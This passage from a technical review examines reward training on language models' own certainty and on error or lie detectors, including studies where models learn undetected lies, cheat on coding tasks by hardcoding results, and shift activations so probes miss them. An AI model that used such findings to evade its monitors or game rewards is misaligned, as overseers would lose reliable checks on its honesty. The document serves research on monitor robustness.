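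Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, small differences in certainty count as much as large ones. Two answers with self-certainties of 20.0 and 20.1 get advantages of −1 and 1, just as answers with 10 and 30 would. So the pressure towards certainty doesn't weaken as the answers become more alike.

The outcome also depends on which model computes the score. When a frozen copy of the original model computed it, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to inflate its score by padding its answers, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training scored itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that letting the score change with the model prevents exploitation.

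Zhao and colleagues also tried the entropy reward on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, it produced a single repeated character whatever the prompt. On the 3B model, the entropy reward reached about the same peak as Intuitor and then declined. Intuitor also failed at first on larger models, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and draw more samples per problem.

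The main runs were also short, at 50 to 117 steps. For the 3B model, the 58 steps on maths were about one pass through the training problems. That is long enough to show that the method can work, but much too short to show that it stays stable.

### What happens in longer runs

He et al. ran this kind of training for much longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, with majority votes as the reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained with the correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on the test problems and the accuracy of the majority votes both fell. The model's entropy also dropped faster than the copy's.

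In tests across five rewards, nearly every setting of the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened to the model |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
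| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Low token entropy | Repetitive text |

The short responses arise because each added token lowers the probability of the whole response. A response of 10 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of 0.35, while one of 100 such tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then lower its average entropy by adding predictable text. In both cases the score improves without any change in how much the model knows, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to find errors.

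These results don't contradict Intuitor's over the length of its runs. He et al. also found self-certainty to be one of the more durable rewards, and it lasted through a full pass over a larger set of problems. But the results do conflict with the broader claim that computing the score with the current model prevents exploitation, since doing so seems to delay the problem instead.

The ranking of the rewards also varies between experiments. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B reasoning model on programming problems with four certainty rewards and no KL penalty. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on Intuitor. This time, accuracy declined the most with self-certainty, falling to 9.3% on LiveCodeBench by step 200. GRPO with real test cases had reached 15.4% at step 100.

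All four certainty rewards shortened the model's responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while responses under GRPO stayed at about 5,300. Uncertainty per token fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.92 under GRPO, largely because the model stopped writing the long chains of reasoning it had started with. Accuracy under the token-entropy reward briefly reached 16.6% at step 30, so a developer who stopped training there would have seen only an improvement.

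A reward based on the model's own verdict held up better in one test. He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check its own solutions. The accuracy of its verdicts fell around step 200 as it learned to exploit them, but then recovered to above 50% while its solutions kept improving. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. A model that misremembers a birthday has no such easy check, so this result is weak evidence about Yes/No detectors on factual questions.

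### The initial preference usually wins

A theorem by He and colleagues predicts that such rewards strengthen whatever answer the model already favours. To observe this, they trained the model on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its top answer was correct. In the other three, it corrected a wrong answer twice and made a correct answer wrong once.

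Training made the model confident in answers that were wrong at the start and stayed wrong. This is direct evidence because He and colleagues tracked correctness and confidence on the same answers, but it comes from a small model trained on one problem for 100 rounds.

He and colleagues showed the effect more clearly in a larger experiment. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most frequent answer was nearly always wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples, and trained the model on them using majority votes as the training signal. After 100 steps, the votes were wrong every time, and the samples increasingly agreed. A detector that compares samples would have found less and less disagreement while the errors remained, which is evasion as defined earlier.

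The same training improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems, so a developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that it had worked.

He and colleagues saw a similar transfer from single problems. They trained the model on six problems whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, and it began to answer two other problems correctly. These two were favourable test cases because the model had also corrected them when it trained on them directly. The result therefore shows that such transfer is possible but not that it is common.

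### Why a few problems are safer than many

In experiments by He and colleagues, the effect on accuracy depended on the number of training problems. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Accuracy held up with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more it fell while the reward rose. They suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems through small, local changes. After training, the model's output distribution had moved 0.057 nats from the original with 32 problems and about twice as far with 512.

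Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a fuller explanation based on parameters that the problems share. In his simplest model, each problem $i$ has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ affects all problems and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. In a real model, $v$ could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three samples per problem and a majority vote, the average push on the log-odds is

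$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. The push always favours the answer that is already ahead. If different problems favour different answers, their pushes on $v$ cancel out. But a small imbalance grows as long as the problems are undecided, meaning that $p$ lies between about 0.21 and 0.79.

The outcome depends on a race. Each problem has to become confident in its own answer before the shared preference takes over. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only one $N$th of the training signal, while $v$ collects signal from all of them. More problems therefore mean a longer period of indecision in which the imbalance can grow. The number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly

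$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

where $F_0$ is the push at the starting confidence and $F^*$, about 0.096, is its largest value. Ding fitted the 2.6 to simulations. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model starts with a probability of 0.62 for its favoured answers, the formula gives about 500 problems, and the simulations gave 536. With a starting probability of 0.75 it gives about 10,000. Above 0.79, the simple model never collapses.

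Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned to say which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. In the ordinary version, training with majority votes often led the model to give the same answer to every question. Its samples then agreed perfectly, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Ding then changed the design so that no parameter could push all answers in the same direction, and the model never collapsed to a single answer. When he put a shared parameter back, the collapse returned. This is strong evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

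His formula is much less useful for deciding whether a given training run is safe. Its predictions from the starting network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. In one setup where almost no question started in the undecided range, 17 of 42 runs still collapsed. The simple model leaves out some of the ways parameters change during training, and a large language model has many more shared directions.

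Ding also tried a bonus for giving the two answers equally often across questions. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed some pattern unrelated to the task. The network was as certain as before. A developer who checked only for variety in the answers would have missed the failure.

### Wrong votes and the cost of correcting them

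A majority vote is unreliable for grading answers when the model usually gets the question wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case with two possible answers, where the most likely answer is wrong whenever a sample is less than 50% likely to be correct. Taking more samples then makes the vote less accurate. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of fifteen only 21% of the time.

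Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how much wrong votes contribute to collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on maths with the correct answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes with the wrong ones removed. Performance with all the votes improved briefly and then fell sharply. The votes became less and less accurate before the fall. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable.

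This fits Ding's account. In his simulations, the votes were right on 80% of the problems at first, and the shared preference then turned many of them wrong. Removing wrong votes would interrupt that process. Wrong votes alone aren't enough to ruin a model, since almost all the votes on He and colleagues' 32 problems were wrong and accuracy on other problems still rose. The danger comes from many wrong votes that push the model in the same direction. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses that votes can get worse during training, so a check at the start may not be enough.

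Removing wrong votes requires an answer key, which these methods were meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that uses correct answers for only 20% of the problems. Their system predicts which votes are reliable, requests answers where a correction would change the update most, and drops the remaining doubtful problems. It performed better than majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with all the correct answers. In a preliminary comparison, getting answers for randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse.

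They measure the value of a correction by how much it changes the GRPO advantages. Suppose three of four samples give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. Majority voting gives each wrong answer an advantage of 0.58 and the right one −1.73, and the correct key reverses the signs. But if all four samples give the same wrong answer, they get equal rewards under either key, so the correction has no effect on training. A confident error is therefore hard for a detector to find and hard for this kind of training to fix, even after someone has paid for the right answer.

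### Do the scores still separate right from wrong?

In the collapses, models made many errors with high agreement or low entropy, but most of these studies don't report how well certainty ranks right answers above wrong ones. Two of them tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty for right and wrong answers on MATH500 using the Mann–Whitney test, which rests on the same pairwise comparisons as AUROC. Training with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, raised it overall. Self-certainty nevertheless separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after GRPO training, so the reward had apparently not made the signal less useful at that point in training.

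Jin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on LiveCodeBench after 105 steps, with eight answers per problem. They report the rank-biserial correlation, which is twice the AUROC minus one, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. After training with any of the four certainty rewards, certainty separated right from wrong programs less well than it did after GRPO. Certainty had risen for both groups, and they overlapped more. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding certainty harms a detector, although the comparison is with GRPO, not with the model before training.

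The two results may come from different stages of the same process. Zhao and colleagues tested a model that was still improving, while Jin and colleagues tested one that had already lost most of its reasoning. But the models, tasks and KL penalties also differed. Each study measured separation at only one point in training, and neither tested semantic entropy.

Training on a model's own answers can also raise confidence without any reward for certainty. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and then fine-tuned it on its answers, five times over. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, the model became more confident, but AUROC hardly changed (0.711 before and 0.704 after). On the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from about 16 errors in 120 answers to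 about 24. AUROC can therefore stay nearly constant while accuracy falls among the answers that users are most likely to trust.

Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence to training on each answer twice and to a sampling method that left out unlikely tokens. When they removed both, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat. In another variant, the model trained only on the half of its answers that it was most confident about, which is close to rewarding certainty. It became more overconfident than a copy trained on a random half, but AUROC was about the same (0.725 and 0.721). The comparison includes only one run of the model trained on the confident half.

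The ranking can also go wrong without a certainty reward. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens during training with an ordinary correctness reward. Entropy started at about 1.6 for both right and wrong answers, then fell faster for the wrong ones and ended up lower for them on average. A detector that used only the entropy at those tokens could have rated the wrong answers as more likely to be correct. The entropy of whole answers might behave differently.

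Jin and colleagues also checked whether a model can recover if the developer switches to a correctness reward. After 50 steps on self-certainty, 40 steps of GRPO brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. They describe this late damage as hard to reverse, but it was much less so with the other rewards. With token entropy, the model recovered to 15.1% after 50 steps and 14.8% after 105. The recovery tests tracked accuracy, response length and certainty, so it remains unknown whether the scores also became better at separating right programs from wrong ones.

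## Experiments that put a detector's score in the reward

Rewards for certainty favour low entropy on every answer, right or wrong. A developer with a working error detector can instead lower the reward only when the detector flags an answer. The model can avoid this penalty by making fewer errors or, because real detectors miss some errors, by making the kind that the detector misses. Experiments have produced both outcomes, in one case with the same detector at different thresholds.

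Most of these experiments used probes, which read a model's activations instead of its output probabilities. Training affects activations and output probabilities differently, so a result for probes may not hold for detectors that read output probabilities.

### A reward for correcting false claims

The most encouraging result comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. The model first answered about 21,000 questions that call for many facts, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, then checked about five million claims in the answers and marked 23% as unsupported.

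Prasad and colleagues used Gemini's labels to train four probes. The first finds the claims in a text, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. The third grades the model's attempts to correct a false claim by replacing it with a true one, and the fourth grades its attempts to retract a false claim without replacing it.

During training, Gemma writes an answer and the probes flag doubtful claims in it. Gemma then chooses to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim and writes a short passage to do so. For corrections and retractions, the reward is the grading probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. Training lasted about 360 steps.

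The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only about 10 of those 58 percentage points came from a change in what the model writes without help. About 35 came from the model writing more cautiously after seeing corrections and retractions that the system inserted while it was writing. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for the other 13 or so by resolving false claims.

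Part of the rest of the reduction doesn't require training with this reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article on the same work, reports that the original Gemma gets a 24.9% reduction because inserted passages make it more cautious. The 58% figure also depends on drawing 32 candidates for each correction or retraction and using the probes to pick the best.

The 10% is small, but the model achieved it while making about as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6). In a blind comparison, Gemini picked the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so some of its mistakes could count in the system's favour. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand to limit this risk.

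The probes still worked after training. The probe for false claims now read the trained model's activations. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 56% to 61% of the false claims, and 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false. The grading probes identified successful corrections and retractions about equally well from the original model's activations and the trained model's, although this test covered only one training run.

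This is weaker evidence about error detectors than it may seem, because the reward never included the score of the probe for false claims. The reward depended on how well the model dealt with a claim after that probe had flagged it, so getting false claims past the probe earned the model nothing. The model had a direct incentive to fool only the two grading probes, which still worked after 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to make good corrections was easier than fooling the probes, but add that this could change with further training.

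Goodfire's general principle for using a model's internals in training is to avoid working against what the model is already learning. The correction task fits this principle because the reward and the probes favour the same behaviour, but a developer would go against it by penalizing alarms while the rest of the reward favours confident guessing.

In a second favourable case, *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to recognize padding, the text a model writes after its reasoning already contains enough for the right answer. During GRPO, any solution that the probe scored above a threshold received zero reward. On programming problems, the share of solutions the probe flagged at a separate, stricter cut-off fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate language model that didn't see the probe's scores also judged 73% of the reasoning to be free of padding, up from 49%.

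The probe's AUROC in an audit was 1.000 before, during and after training, so the model had apparently reduced the padding without hiding it. But the audit examples may have been unusually easy to tell apart, since the same probe had reached only 0.928 on held-out programming data before training. Parekh and Goyal also ran each condition only once, and padding isn't an error, so the model loses little by cutting it.

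### Lies that pay if nobody catches them

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a reward that conflicts with honesty. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks the model about background information it has. Each conversation comes with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the background. They trained the detector, a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the data.

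The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie when they don't notice it, while expensive reviewers always prefer the truth but see only the answers that the detector flags. A truthful answer is therefore worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and these values determine how often each answer wins when the reviewers compare a pair. By the paper's formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie does so 12% of the time, though the paper gives the second figure as 5%.

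Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences, using either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, a reward model first learned to imitate the reviewers' choices. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, and the original model for comparison:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
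| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO made the model more honest than it had been at the start when the detector was sensitive. With a less sensitive detector, the trained model lied almost every time and usually escaped detection. The shift between these outcomes is abrupt and happens where the detector catches somewhere between 60% and 75% of the lies.

An average lie stops paying long before that point. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector is worth

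$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

on average, which is more than the 1 for telling the truth only if $t$ is below one third. At $t = 0.6$, such a lie is worth 0.2. The models could profit from lying at that level only because they had come to favour lies that the detector missed. The share of errors that a detector catches before training can therefore be far too optimistic about what it will catch afterwards.

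Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favoured honesty, including a detector that catches most lies and little exploration during training. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, so the model can learn to tell lies the detector misses. DPO trains only on supplied pairs of answers, and it kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detector settings.

The third condition is strong KL regularization towards an honest reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies under a weak KL penalty, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as the penalty grew. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength mattered much less. This finding may be hard to use, because developers of reasoning models increasingly train with weak KL penalties or none.

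When the reward model was more accurate, GRPO needed a better detector to produce an honest model. With a reward model that had learned the exact values of 2, 1 and −1, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The more accurate reward model was better at identifying which lies went undetected.

The lying models could sometimes still be distinguished from honest ones. Many answers from the model in the third row of the table scored just below the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms, so part of the drop in detection was due to where the threshold was set.

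Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies. Their probe can do this with few false alarms because its AUROC is 0.993. Yona and colleagues found that factual-error detectors usually have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 has to flag about 54% of right answers to catch 90% of wrong ones. A reward that punished every flagged answer would discourage many correct answers.

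False alarms can also undo the benefit. A preliminary version of the experiment, without expensive reviewers, treated every flagged answer as a lie, even if it was truthful. Lying fell as the detector became more sensitive, but rose again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies, because it was also flagging many truthful answers.

### Penalties and altered activations

In their main results, Cundy and Gleave had the detector read the original model's activations even when another model had written the text, so the trained models got past a detector whose internals hadn't changed. Scoring with a frozen copy makes the score depend only on the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper that uses a probe to reward useful practice problems, gives this as its reason for freezing the model the probe reads. But a frozen detector can still misjudge some texts, and training can make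 those texts more common.

When the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can also lower the probe's score by changing those activations, even if the text stays the same. To study this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks that a model can pass by hardcoding the expected results, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a deception probe was triggered. Some models stayed honest, and others cheated without the probe catching them. A large penalty together with strong KL regularization favoured honesty.

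They also argue that the penalty itself doesn't reward altered activations. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for text $y$, $s_\theta(y)$ the probe's score on the activations of the model with weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The full gradient of the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y) - \lambda s_\theta(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla s_\theta(y)\bigr]$$

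The first term changes how often the model writes each text. The second would change the model's activations on a given text to lower the probe's score. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO treat the reward as a plain number and compute only the first term. If an update lowered the probe's score equally on every answer in a group, the group's average would fall by the same amount, so the advantages would stay the same and training would not reinforce the change.

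Activations drift during reinforcement learning because the weights that determine the model's text also determine its activations. According to the *Atlas*, this drift can weaken a probe with or without a penalty.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it could earn rewards by cheating, and ran each experiment ten times. In the programming setting, most runs still ended in cheating when the model was penalized for triggering a probe on its own activations. The model first settled on kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its activations also changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to encourage such changes.

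This is consistent with the gradient argument, which only rules out a direct push on the activations. But Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty contributes to the drift. When they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the probe's scores didn't drift, although the model still learned to cheat. One possible reason is that penalizing an answer makes its text less likely, which changes the weights that produce that text, while dropping it doesn't. Drift also tended to increase with penalty strength, but the correlation was only 0.24, so strength accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift between runs.

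The penalty could be too weak or too strong. Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, because it still earned enough reward to be worthwhile even when the probe sometimes caught it. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often. But with the strongest version, in which the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers, because training had come to favor avoiding the penalty over solving the problem.

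Wong and colleagues also tested how much a detector's accuracy matters when its errors have no pattern, using detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy that they simulated by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These did at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, unlike a real detector's consistent mistakes on certain texts. With the 90% version, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

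Detectors that read output probabilities consistently miss confident errors. Training that penalizes a model for setting off the detector could make these errors more common by steering the model towards claims it makes confidently, even if its probabilities on individual questions don't change.

One of Wong and colleagues' experiments tested hallucination directly. The model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of factual claims, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. Without a detector, it learned to make more claims at the expense of accuracy. Adding a plain probe penalty did nothing to stop this. The probe had caught 68% of such cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned the behaviour.

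A better design reduced the problem only slightly for the probe. The problem disappeared with a larger language model as the judge, a lower threshold and easier training problems. The poor result for the probe tempers Goodfire's result, but the two experiments differ in more than the use of a frozen copy. Goodfire rewarded good corrections, while Wong and colleagues used a penalty to counter a reward that favoured long lists of facts.

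Some safety researchers oppose using probes in training at all because they want to keep them for checking the finished model. Others reply that every reward is an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants, and that only experiments can show whether rewards based on activations do more damage than the usual rewards.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping one detector out of training. This is a sensible compromise, but that detector may share the weaknesses of the one used in training. Wong and colleagues tested judges that read only the text and found that the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, while three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%.

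### Why output probabilities have less protection

According to the gradient argument, probes have some protection because policy-gradient training changes the probability of a text directly and a probe's score only as a side effect. A logit-based detector lacks this protection because the logits it reads define the probability of every text, so training changes them directly.

This is already true for a single token. If the model samples token $a$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to each logit $z_v$ is

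$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_a & \text{if } v = a \\ -p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training on an answer with a positive advantage therefore raises the logits of that answer's tokens and lowers all the others. This happens with any reward, including one unrelated to uncertainty.

Suppose a developer now adds a detector that flags answers with a low log-probability. Using this score as the reward, the full gradient is

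$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]$$

The second term is again the one that policy-gradient training leaves out. For a probe, leaving it out removes the direct push on the activations. Here it makes no difference, because the term is always zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

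The average log-probability is minus the entropy over whole answers, so the ordinary update already contains the complete push towards lower entropy. (Dividing by the length of the answer, as many detectors do, makes this inexact when lengths vary.)

This is the same pressure as in the experiments that reward certainty, and a frozen copy doesn't prevent it. If the reward is the log-probability under the frozen copy, and the same copy is the reference for KL regularization, the optimum is

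$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

which is equivalent to lowering the temperature of whole answers to $\beta/(1+\beta)$. If the model chooses between two answers, a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.69 when $\beta = 1$ and to 0.99 when $\beta = 0.1$. The frozen copy would still give that answer 0.60, so its probabilities keep the original information, but with the smaller $\beta$ a detector that reads the trained model sees near certainty.

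The signal can remain even when protection falls. The same change applies to every such question, so exact probabilities still rank them in the original order, as in the earlier example of sharpening. If the reward also includes a reliable check for correctness, the model will stop making some errors instead of becoming confident in them.

With an ordinary reward, a probe's signal can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes, whereas a model can't change how often it gives an answer without changing that answer's probability. Reading something other than output probabilities doesn't by itself make a probe safe, as the drift in Wong and colleagues' runs shows. The argument also stops applying if a developer trains the weights directly to lower the probe's score, which restores the term that policy-gradient training leaves out.

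### Deliberate changes to the uncertainty signals

None of the experiments above used a logit-based error detector in the reward. More direct evidence about these signals comes from attempts to disrupt them. A 2024 study showed that fine-tuning can change a model's measured uncertainty on multiple-choice questions without changing its answers. In January 2026, another group reported that fine-tuning a small fraction of a model's weights can weaken several hallucination detectors, including some based on uncertainty and some based on activations.

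Both results show that a model's probabilities can stop indicating errors even if its answers barely change. They don't show how likely this is in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately trained for it. A developer who trains for correct answers or helpful conversation has no such objective, and the controlled comparisons with correctness rewards found much smaller effects on AUROC. The deliberate experiments matter more to someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown source, because a detector that worked on the original model may not work on the fine-tuned one.

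## What spam, malware and watermark detection can and cannot show

For more than twenty years, people have tried to get past spam filters and malware scanners. Many of these detectors did well in their makers' tests and much worse later. Their record is evidence about language models only by analogy, and the analogy is closer on some points than others.

### A fixed rule and an opponent who responds

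*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game. The filter learns a rule from past messages. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost changes that get each spam message past the rule, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Legitimate messages stay unchanged.

They simulated one round of this game with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which accounted for the spammer's best response, missed 93. This is a best case, because the second filter used the spammer's exact costs and strategy. When the spammer had to keep the meaning of each word, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the second filter missed 164.

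The ordinary filter performed much better when email changed for reasons unrelated to the filter. When trained on one collection of email and tested on another, it did only slightly worse than a filter trained on the second collection.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, developed a more general theory. A player called Jury publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant has features $x$, can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses

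$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y\,\bigl[f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr]$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

For a small example, suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and that a case deserves acceptance if its original score is at least 50:

| Threshold | Cost of each added point | Original scores that end up accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
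| 50 | Nobody can change | 50 and above | 0% |
| 50 | 0.2 | Above 40 | 10% |
| 60 | 0.2 | Above 50 | 0% |
| 60 | 0.1 | Above 40 | 10% |
| 60 | Nobody can change | 60 and above | 10% |

In Jury's test on old data, which corresponds to the first row, the rule looks perfect. Once cases can raise their scores at a cost of 0.2 per point, they can gain just under 10 points, and a tenth of all cases are accepted without deserving it. Raising the threshold to 60 corrects this, but only if Jury has estimated the cost correctly. Deserving cases that start between 50 and 60 also have to bear the cost of gaining points they didn't need before. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this burden with a similar threshold.

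Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of cost functions, a shifted threshold of this kind is close to the best rule available. For arbitrary cost functions, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. They tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and the assumed cost function was partly wrong. The experiment shows what a calculating opponent could do to a filter, but because the spammers were again simulated, it doesn't show how real ones behave.

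### Malware detectors over twelve years

For real opponents, there are long collections of malware. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and then tested them on later apps without any updates. These are the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and for a small neural network:

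| Detector | Test period | Malware missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| LightGBM | 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| LightGBM | 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |
| Neural network | 2013–14 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.995 |
| Neural network | 2016–17 | 52.0% | 4.0% | 0.827 |
| Neural network | 2018–25 | 64.4% | 1.1% | 0.840 |

In the last period both detectors missed nearly two thirds of the malware, but the neural network still ranked malware above benign apps fairly well. False alarms had also become rarer, so a lower threshold could have recovered some of the lost detections. The rest were lost because the ranking had worsened. On an older set of Android apps, LightGBM's miss rate rose from 22% to 45%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.957. A high miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how much signal has been lost, both in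 malware detection and in language models.

The results also don't show how much of the decline came from evasion. Haque and colleagues name malware authors' adaptation as the most significant cause of such drift, but Android and its legitimate apps also changed over the same years.

The usual remedy is to label new examples and retrain. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes this as expensive, and *Trident* (2026) says the same of malware, which experts must label. One way to save money is to retrain only when the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used 400 experiments to compare this with no retraining and with retraining at regular intervals. Retraining only after a detected change was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and needed fewer new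 models.

Malware researchers can check for change without labels by comparing the features of newer and older programs. The owner of an error detector could similarly compare entropies from before and after a model update. A shift would be a good reason to collect labelled answers, but it wouldn't show whether the detector's AUROC had fallen.

Security researchers have also looked for features that are hard for attackers to change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that an attacker can alter almost any feature that a scanner collects without running the program, because the target never looks at the code. It proposes a set of features chosen to resist such changes. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) relies on features tied to the malicious function. This works because malware has to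 do something harmful. Errors don't have to keep low confidence in the same way, because a wrong date is equally wrong at a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

### Watermarks and the quality of the text

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output to identify that output later. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which have to survive only a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which have to survive anything an attacker with limited computing power can do without substantially lowering the quality of the text.

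Strong watermarks are provably impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how good an answer is. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough and, when repeated, lead reasonably quickly to a representative range of good answers. An attacker much weaker than the model can then obtain an unmarked answer at least as good as the original, even if detection requires a secret key. The new answer doesn't have to keep the original's meaning, so for a student's essay, any other essay that would get the same grade will do.

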